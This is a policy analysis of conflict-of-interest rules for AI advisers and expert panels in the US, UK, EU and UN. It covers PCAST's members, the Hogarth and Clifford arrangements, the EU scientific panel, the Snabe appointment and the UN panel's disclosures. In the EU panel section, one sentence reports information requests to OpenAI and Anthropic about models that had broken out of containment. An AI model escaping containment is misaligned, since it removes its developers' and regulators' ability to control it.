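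The ethics rules for committee members depend on whether the department appoints them as special government employees or as representatives. If it appointed Clark as a special government employee, for his own expertise, he had to report his Anthropic shares and follow Section 208. The small-holdings exemption does not cover shares in a private company, so he would have needed a waiver to advise on a rule for AI developers. If it appointed him as a representative, to speak for AI developers, these requirements did not apply. Professors on such a committee seem to be special government employees, while union and trade association officials seem more like representatives.

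The committee had so many members that no single company could control its recommendations, but this breadth probably also reduced its influence. A group that includes both Microsoft and a trade union will tend to agree on subjects such as research funding and training, and leave out the questions that divide them.

The Department of Homeland Security set up its AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024 to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airports. The 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor were also members. Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary at the time, wanted practical advice from people who build and use the technology. Critics objected that he was asking AI companies to help write the standards for their own products.

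The secretary of homeland security has unusual freedom over such a board because the department's founding law lets the secretary exempt its advisory committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) by publishing a notice. The chief executives also fit the definition of representative members, since part of their value to the board was that they could commit their companies. Representative members would not have had to report any shares they owned.

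In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a framework, developed with its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, that suggested voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators. Because the framework was voluntary, a board member with a conflict of interest could do less harm. But AI companies had an interest in keeping it voluntary, and their presence on the board may have made binding rules less likely. The board did not last long enough for this to become clear, because the new administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

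### The president's science council

President Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in January 2025 but appointed no outside members until March 2026. In February 2026, members of Congress wrote to the council's co-chairs to ask for more transparency about it (Foushee, 2026). The White House then named 13 members in addition to the co-chairs, David Sacks and presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios. The council can have up to 24 members in all.

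| Members | Organisations | AI policies that could affect them |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Lisa Su | Nvidia, AMD | Limits on chip exports |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Sergey Brin | Meta, Google | Rules for AI developers |
| Larry Ellison, Safra Catz, Michael Dell | Oracle (two seats), Dell | Support for data centres |
| Marc Andreessen, David Friedberg, Fred Ehrsam | Andreessen Horowitz, private investor, Coinbase | Rules for start-ups and cryptocurrency |
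| Jacob DeWitte, Bob Mumgaard | Oklo (nuclear power), Commonwealth Fusion Systems | Power supply for data centres |
| John Martinis | University of California, Santa Barbara | Research funding |

R&D World concluded that all 13 had a financial stake in AI. That conclusion relies on a broad definition of a stake, since the two energy companies benefit mainly because data centres need electricity. But the largest stakes are clear. Brin, Zuckerberg, Ellison, Dell and Huang were together worth $874 billion at the end of March, mostly in shares of companies they founded.

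Oracle's two members also have an interest in OpenAI, which has no seat on the council. Oracle has an agreement with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion over five years, so a rule that slowed OpenAI's growth could cost Oracle a great deal. Trump left out Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman (Goldman, 2026, *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*). Council members can therefore share an AI company's interests even when its chief executive is left out.

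The council's legal position is not entirely clear. The executive order, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (Federal Register, 2025), gives the president's FACA duties to the energy secretary "insofar as" the act applies. It also lets the council create subcommittees that report to it, which FACA would normally exempt. The order calls outside members "distinguished individuals and representatives", which could describe either special government employees or representatives under ethics rules. The members are unpaid, but special government employees can be unpaid too, so this doesn't settle which category applies.

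The White House did not mention the members' ethics status or any waivers when it announced their appointments. If Huang is a special government employee, he needs a waiver before he can help the council advise on chip exports, but he does not need one if he is a representative of the chip industry. Anyone can ask for a copy of such a waiver.

The order also allows the co-chairs to seek security clearances for members so that the council can advise on classified matters. Besides the risk of biased advice, this could give members information that other investors lack. Insider-trading law would still apply, but a representative member files no report that could reveal a suspicious trade.

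Critics have focused on who is missing. AIP, a physics organisation that follows science policy, called the membership, which includes only one university scientist, a striking departure from the councils it examined from the previous four presidents. Scientific American counted at least nine billionaires. None of the first 13 members comes from a trade union, a consumer group or an organisation that studies AI risks, so the list is hard to call balanced on questions such as whether AI companies should need a licence.

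Defenders of the council point to its members' achievements. Sacks called them some of "the world’s most accomplished leaders in science and technology", MeriTalk reported. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, and Martinis won a Nobel Prize, according to the National Academies' *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Zuckerberg and Nvidia said the council would strengthen the US position in AI, according to The American Bazaar. These arguments support the members' competence but do not address their conflicts of interest.

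The council may matter less than its membership suggests, because several members can already reach the president directly. Huang, for example, doesn't need a seat to express his views, though a recommendation from the council might give them more authority.

### Fellows and staff with outside funding

Outside funders also pay some of the people who help Congress and federal agencies with AI. In 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Winters writes that they included Marc Aidinoff, who became the office's chief of staff. Winters also writes that the office's lawyers urged another employee to withdraw from a fellowship that Schmidt Futures funded. Schmidt, who was investing in AI companies at the time, was therefore helping to pay for the office that advised the president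 on AI.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico reported in October 2023 that its main funder was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Critics said the fellows drew attention away from AI's present harms and towards licensing rules that might protect the leading AI companies. Horizon replied that its funders do not select the fellows or direct their work.

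That December, Politico reported that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had used money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia to place AI fellows in Senate offices. The concern this time was that the fellows would favour the industry. The association also said its donors had no influence over the fellows' work.

Both cases involve the same kind of financial conflict. A fellow's stipend doesn't rise or fall with an AI bill, so the fellow has much less to gain than a shareholder. But fellows may want another grant or a job with an organisation that shares the donor's views, and a programme that regularly produced staff its donor disliked might lose its funding. Selection probably matters more than money, because people who already worry about AI catastrophes are more likely to apply to a programme known for that concern, and they would give the same advice if someone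 else paid them.

Section 208 applies to a fellow who becomes an executive branch employee. If the fellow still works for the sponsoring organisation, the law treats that organisation's financial interests as the fellow's own, but not those of its donors. A fellow whose employer depends on a donor with a large stake in an AI company could therefore advise on rules for that company without triggering the law. Section 208 does not apply to fellows in Congress, although under House ethics guidance, offices should not give fellows work that would benefit their sponsor.

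Small offices would lose a lot if Congress banned these fellowships, because many have nobody else who understands how AI models work. Congress could replace the donors by funding the fellowships itself, at a modest cost. Until then, each office could publish its fellows' names, their sponsors and the sponsors' main donors, whether the money comes from Nvidia or from people who want AI development to slow down.

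### How to use industry's knowledge

Governments need information that only AI companies can provide, such as what a new model can do before its release, what a safety test costs or how quickly a chip factory can expand. An academic may learn these facts a year later or never. Conflict rules also place a burden on advisers, since special government employees must file financial reports before they can advise. FAS, a science policy organisation, argues for reducing that burden so that experts keep agreeing to serve.

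A company can share its knowledge with an advisory committee without voting on the recommendation, just as companies already testify before Congress. The committee could question Nvidia about the effects of an export limit, hear from a competitor and a security expert, and then write its advice without any chipmaker present. This works best for rules that directly affect the companies' profits, and less well for highly technical standards, where a company's expert may need to correct a mistake in a late draft.

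Congressional witnesses can also have conflicts of interest. When Schmidt testified to a House committee in May 2023, he represented his non-profit. The form he completed, *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (Schmidt, 2023), asked about federal grants and contracts from the previous 36 months. House witnesses don't have to list the shares they own. Adding a question about investments in companies affected by the hearing would be a simple fix.

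A cap on conflicted members would still let some experts with conflicts serve. If people with large AI stakes could hold no more than a quarter of PCAST's 24 seats, the limit would be six. Twelve of the first 13 members are technology executives or investors, so about half the council would have a stake even if the president filled every remaining seat with people who had none. Six of those twelve members would have to leave for the council to meet the limit.

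A cap on advisers with financial conflicts is hard to maintain when experts are scarce. Congress limited conflict-of-interest waivers for drug advisory committees in 2007, then dropped the limit in 2012 after complaints that the committees were difficult to fill. A cap also needs a fair definition of a conflict. If it counted an Nvidia executive but not the owner of an AI auditing firm or an employee of a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws, it would replace one set of interests with another. A cap also limits conflicted members' votes more than their influence, since one persuasive executive can sway a committee of 24.

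Publishing members' interests would be the easiest reform. The government could list the AI companies in which each member has a stake, but leave out the amounts to protect some of the members' privacy. The list should cover representatives as well as special government employees. An ethics office, not the members, should send it to the officials who receive a committee's report, so that the officials feel freer to reject the advice.

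Strict rules for committees could also push advice into private. An executive who loses a seat on PCAST can still meet privately with White House officials without filing an ethics form, so excluding industry completely would be a mistake. It would be better to give companies a few seats for technical work, hear them as witnesses on rules that affect their profits, and publish the interests of everyone involved. Officials could also record their private meetings with AI companies about pending decisions.

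## AI advisers and expert panels in the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United Nations

Governments outside the United States also rely on AI experts who invest in AI companies or work for them. Britain negotiates terms with each adviser. The European Union bars people who currently work for AI companies from its main expert panel, though not from every advisory post. The United Nations requires its panel members to disclose their interests, but as of July 2026 it had not published these disclosures.

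### British rules for ministers and advisers

Under the Ministerial Code, British ministers must avoid any conflict, or reasonable appearance of one, between their public duties and private interests. A new minister gives a list of interests to the department's permanent secretary, its most senior civil servant. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards also reviews the list. The prime minister decides what happens to a minister who breaks the code. Special advisers, political aides whom ministers appoint as temporary civil servants, also declare their interests to the permanent secretary.

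Outside experts on AI often fit neither category. When Matt Clifford became the prime minister's AI adviser in January 2025, the government told Parliament that the role was an unpaid direct appointment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Matt Clifford* (2025). Such appointees at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) follow a code for board members of public bodies, which requires them to declare their own and close relatives' interests. Each adviser also has a separate agreement with the department that sets out what they must sell or avoid, so terms can vary widely between advisers. A British adviser who ignores these terms breaks the code and a letter of appointment, whereas a US official who breaks Section 208 commits a crime.

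### Ian Hogarth's sales

Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups, became chair of the UK government's AI taskforce in June 2023. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised that he would sell his personal holdings in companies building large AI models or safety tools for them.

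*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, published by DSIT, lists four investments that fell within the taskforce's work. Hogarth sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although DSIT considered it outside the taskforce's scope.

The sale price was the shares' value in June 2023, not on the day of sale. If an adviser's stake is worth £100,000 when he starts and £150,000 when he sells it eight months later, he still receives £100,000. He gains nothing from any decision that helped the company in between, and the buyer gets a £50,000 discount. The rule protects less well against a fall. If the stake drops to £70,000, nobody will want to pay £100,000 unless a buyer committed to that price at the start. Until he sells, the adviser may still have a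 reason to avoid decisions that would hurt the company. DSIT does not name the buyers of Hogarth's shares, though such a discount could be a valuable favour.

Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm. He agreed to stay out of its investment decisions about companies within the institute's scope and to take no direct economic interest in them, except for passive minority stakes in funds. He therefore gave up nearly all the conflicting interests the department identified. The strength of this protection depends on how the department defined the institute's scope, just as the size of David Sacks's AI portfolio depended on what counted as an AI company.

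### Matt Clifford's frozen investments

From July to September 2024, Matt Clifford, who co-founded the venture capital firm Entrepreneur First, led the review that produced the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. DSIT first published *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2024) on 10 October, five weeks after his time as lead reviewer ended. Readers of the plan could look up his investments when it came out in January 2025, but nobody could have used the declaration to object while he was leading the review.

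DSIT's published list covers 40 companies in which he had invested directly, four more that he held through a partnership, and six private funds. The companies include Helsing, which develops military AI, and the San Francisco Compute Company, which sells access to computing power. The list does not include the value of any holding.

He had to try to sell his shares in only one company, Faculty, for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement. He could keep his other shares, but the department barred him from making new investments in AI, computing and digital skills, and he needed the permanent secretary's written consent to change the size of existing ones. He also had to stay out of public procurement decisions. He could not advise Entrepreneur First on investments during the appointment or for ten weeks afterwards.

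The freeze left existing stakes in place, as the purchase bans proposed in the US Congress would, so it did little to reduce decision bias. Clifford's terms also required him to withdraw from any matter in which he had a financial interest. If this rule had covered general AI policy, he could hardly have done the job, so it presumably applied only to decisions about particular companies.

These terms came with the January 2025 appointment, after the review. The review's own terms of reference said only that officials would work with him to "identify and address any potential conflicts of interest", according to a UK government freedom of information release.

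Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt* accused Clifford of not declaring a role with an AI investment fund. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder that he chaired, did list him as a member of Hakluyt Capital's advisory committee in its *Register of interests* (2025), but it does not publish personal shareholdings. Readers therefore needed both ARIA's register and the government's to get a reasonable picture of his interests.

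Democracy for Sale also understood that DSIT had kept Entrepreneur First's own investments off the list because they were commercially sensitive. According to Clifford's LinkedIn profile, companies built there were worth more than $11 billion. The single entry for Entrepreneur First may therefore have represented a larger interest in AI than many of the other entries combined.

### Clifford's job at Anthropic

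Clifford left the prime minister's office at the end of July 2025 to spend more time with his family, according to TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025). He was still chairing ARIA a year later when he accepted a job at Anthropic. The science minister told Parliament in a letter that officials learned of his plans on 31 July 2026 and agreed conditions in August (McDonald, 2026). Under those conditions, Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and ARIA would make sure that his inside knowledge did not help the company.

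Matt Clifford's job at Anthropic became public on 2 September, while he was chair of ARIA. Two days later Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister that the two roles created a "clear conflict of interest". In the letter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to be managed by recusal. Clifford announced his resignation as ARIA chair on 7 September, saying he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026).

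Recusal was a poor fit for this conflict because much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. A chair who withdrew from everything that might help a leading AI company would miss much of the agency's work. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* repeats Anthropic's statement that Clifford took no part in the commercial discussions and could not see them. That may well be accurate, but ARIA's staff still knew that their chair was going to work for Anthropic.

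The minister let Clifford stay until 6 November to allow an orderly handover, with a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic. The ban offered better protection than recusal because it also stopped Clifford's colleagues from favouring his employer. However, it could also have blocked a partnership that ARIA wanted on its merits.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to help enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models. The panel's work can affect particular companies. In autumn 2026 it contributed questions to official requests for information sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

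The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models as employees, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members had to meet this requirement when they applied and must continue to meet it throughout their two-year term.

The test does not cover shares, past jobs or research grants. Applicants declare those on a form attached to the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025). It asks about:

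- jobs, consulting and unpaid posts in the past five years
- research funding in the past five years, including money that went to the applicant's institution
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one organisation, or with at least 5% of its votes
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect
- past testimony for an organisation, and any post in which the applicant represented interests or defended an opinion on AI
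- relevant interests of a spouse, children or parents

The form covers non-profit organisations as well as companies, so someone who recently worked for a campaign for stricter AI laws must declare that job. It also covers adult children and parents, whom Section 208 leaves out.

The independence test covers fewer interests than the declaration form. An employee of a firm that audits AI models does not work for a provider, and any contract with a provider is held by her employer. The wording therefore seems to let her join the panel, even though her firm would benefit from compulsory audits. She would have to declare the job, and the Commission could then exclude her from work on audits.

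Commission staff decide whether an applicant's declared interest amounts to a conflict. They can reject the applicant, or admit them but bar them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. After appointment, the Commission's AI Office and Joint Research Centre manage conflicts as the panel's secretariat. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the independence or declaration rules. It is also the main recipient of the panel's advice, so it could use a minor conflict as an excuse to remove a member whose warnings were inconvenient. Publishing the reasons for any dismissal would make that harder.

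The Commission publishes members' declarations but asks search engines not to show them in search results, so someone who doesn't already know about the panel may not find them by searching for a member's name.

The panel's voting rules also limit the harm that one conflicted member can do. A formal alert about a dangerous model needs a majority of members (31 of 60), and a request for a company's internal information needs a third (20). One member's vote matters only when the count is very close. A member who drafts an opinion has more influence, and the Commission must consider conflicts when it chooses the drafters.

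The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that the European Commission should eliminate conflicts of interest instead of managing them, because AI companies had spent years funding academics to influence regulators. The final rules do not go that far, since a professor whose laboratory takes money from an AI company may be able to join the panel after declaring the funding.

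ICCL also warned that AI companies could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, as happened in a pharmaceuticals case in March 2024. An AI developer facing a fine could therefore search the panel members' declarations for shares in a competitor.

### Industry's place in the advisory forum

Under the AI Act, companies sit on a separate body, the Advisory Forum. It has 174 members from industry, universities and civil society, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views. The commercial co-chair is an executive at a Portuguese AI company, and the non-commercial co-chair works for a digital rights group.

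Forum members from companies have a similar role to representative members of US committees. But a US committee can include both representatives and independent experts, so readers of its report have to find out which members were independent. The EU's scientific panel and forum give separate opinions, so readers can assume that none of the panel's members was working for an AI provider, and they know that companies helped write the forum's opinions.

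The split between commercial and non-commercial members does not fully show their financial interests. A charity or university department classed as non-commercial may receive grants from an AI company, or from a donor who wants tighter rules. The forum could address this by publishing each member organisation's main funders.

### The Siemens chairman as AI envoy

The Commission was much less strict when it chose a single senior adviser. In June 2026 it appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of the German engineering company Siemens, as an unpaid special adviser on AI in industry until 31 March 2027. *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reports that Siemens had helped to secure a rollback of EU AI rules weeks earlier. Snabe suspended his roles on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, but stayed at Siemens.

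Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that forty-one members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish its conflict assessment and explain its safeguards. The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), an open letter from campaign groups, said no safeguard could remove the conflict. It quoted the Commission's rules, which tell commissioners to ensure that an adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the adviser's duties.

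The Commission replied that Snabe's job at Siemens was not a conflict of interest. Its spokesman said that the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that Snabe was there "for the other side", meaning innovation. This partly addresses the fear that he would weaken enforcement. But Siemens sells AI products to factories, so advice on how factories should adopt AI could directly affect its sales.

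Snabe would probably fail the scientific panel's independence test, because Siemens provides AI systems. The panel's rule is stricter, even though one of its 60 members is likely to have less influence than an adviser who can speak directly to the Commission's president.

In August the Commission said privacy prevented it from releasing documents from its conflict assessment, according to *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* (Borak, 2026). Four civil society organisations took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The case appears in the Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), dated 12 November.

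The Ombudsman can criticise an appointment but cannot cancel it, and its past criticism has not settled the problem. In 2015 the Ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to address concerns about conflicts of interest involving another special adviser, the German politician Edmund Stoiber. The office also opened a wider inquiry into how the Commission checks its special advisers, who numbered about 40 at the time, according to EUbusiness.

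### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years and write an annual summary of research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. They cannot make or enforce rules, so a biased member can do less direct harm than on the EU panel, though governments may still rely on the UN panel's summaries.

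The UN received more than 2,600 applications for the panel from over 140 countries, according to its *FAQ*. The secretary-general recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. This rule keeps any one AI company from dominating the panel, but it does not limit how many members the industry as a whole can have, and some members do come from the private sector.

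The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest and keep the information up to date. An earlier draft (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged them to disclose "actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". A later draft (United Nations, 2025) made disclosure compulsory but dropped those adjectives. The final text still defines conflicts broadly, to include financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality. It does not specify who reviews the disclosures or what happens to a member who hides a conflict.

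One dispute over members' ties involved a government rather than a company. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Assembly still appointed everyone on the list.

In July 2026, researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made a broader complaint in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They objected that the panel had published no declarations of individual members' interests. It had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not disclosed the amounts or conditions of their funding. The researchers stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. Virginia Dignum, one of the five researchers,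 had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel.

Tucker and colleagues also suggested that the report's focus on advanced AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent members. Members may have chosen the subjects they consider most important. But a researcher whose grants depend on concern about catastrophic risk has a professional interest in what the report covers, as does one whose grants depend on concern about AI's present harms. Publishing members' declarations of interests would let readers check for both kinds of funding.

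The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU's scientific panel, so he is subject to two different sets of rules. The public can read the interests he declared to the EU, but as of July the UN had not published its panel members' disclosures.

The UN could make its system more credible without publishing everything. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its authors' declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. A committee would give the UN panel a body to rule on conflicts, and a database would let outsiders find any that a committee had missed or tolerated.

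### How the designs compare

| | Declarations public? | Current AI industry job barred? | Who rules on a conflict? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British AI advisers | Yes, without values | No, but terms vary by adviser | The department's permanent secretary | No penalty in the published terms |
| EU scientific panel | Yes | Yes, for providers of AI | The Commission | The AI Office may dismiss the member |
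| EU special adviser (Snabe) | Conflict assessment withheld | No | The Commission | The Ombudsman may criticise the Commission |
| UN scientific panel | Not as of July 2026 | No | The founding resolution names nobody | The resolution sets no penalty |

In both Britain and the EU, the institution that wants an expert's help also decides whether that expert has a conflict of interest. Outsiders can correct a lenient decision only if they know about the conflict. Onwurah could challenge Clifford's two jobs within days because both were public, but the Commission's critics have had to argue about Snabe without seeing its assessment.

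For unpaid advisers, who have no salary to lose, penalties probably matter less than public declarations. Dismissal can still hurt an adviser's reputation, and it stops further harm, so the UN should at least say who can remove a member and on what grounds.

### Whether stricter rules change advice or shrink the pool

The EU filled all 60 seats on its scientific panel even though it barred employees of AI providers and allowed no more than three experts from any country. Most members work in universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The full panel is good evidence that a bar on current industry jobs can leave enough experts to fill a large panel, as ICCL had predicted.

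A full panel is limited evidence that barring experts with ties to AI providers loses no expertise, because the panel may still lack knowledge that only AI companies' staff have. The Commission could show part of the loss by publishing how many otherwise qualified applicants it rejected for ties to a provider, though that figure would miss people who never applied.

Drug regulation in the United States is a less encouraging example. Congress dropped its limit on conflict waivers after complaints that advisory committees were hard to fill. Each committee needs specialists in a particular kind of medicine, and many of those specialists consult for drug companies. The EU panel can draw on a wider range of fields, including law, security and economics, but a small committee on how to test one type of AI model might face the same shortage as the drug committees.

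The effect on advice is harder to judge. The drug committee study by Lurie and colleagues suggests that excluding members with conflicts changes the vote count more often than the result. The EU panel has existed only since June 2026. Comparing its opinions with the forum's would not isolate the effect of the independence test, because the two bodies differ in many other ways.

A better comparison would be between panel members who worked for an AI company in the past five years and those who did not, since both groups consider the same questions and evidence. The declarations show who is in each group, but researchers would also need to know how each member voted, which the Commission's rules do not require it to publish.
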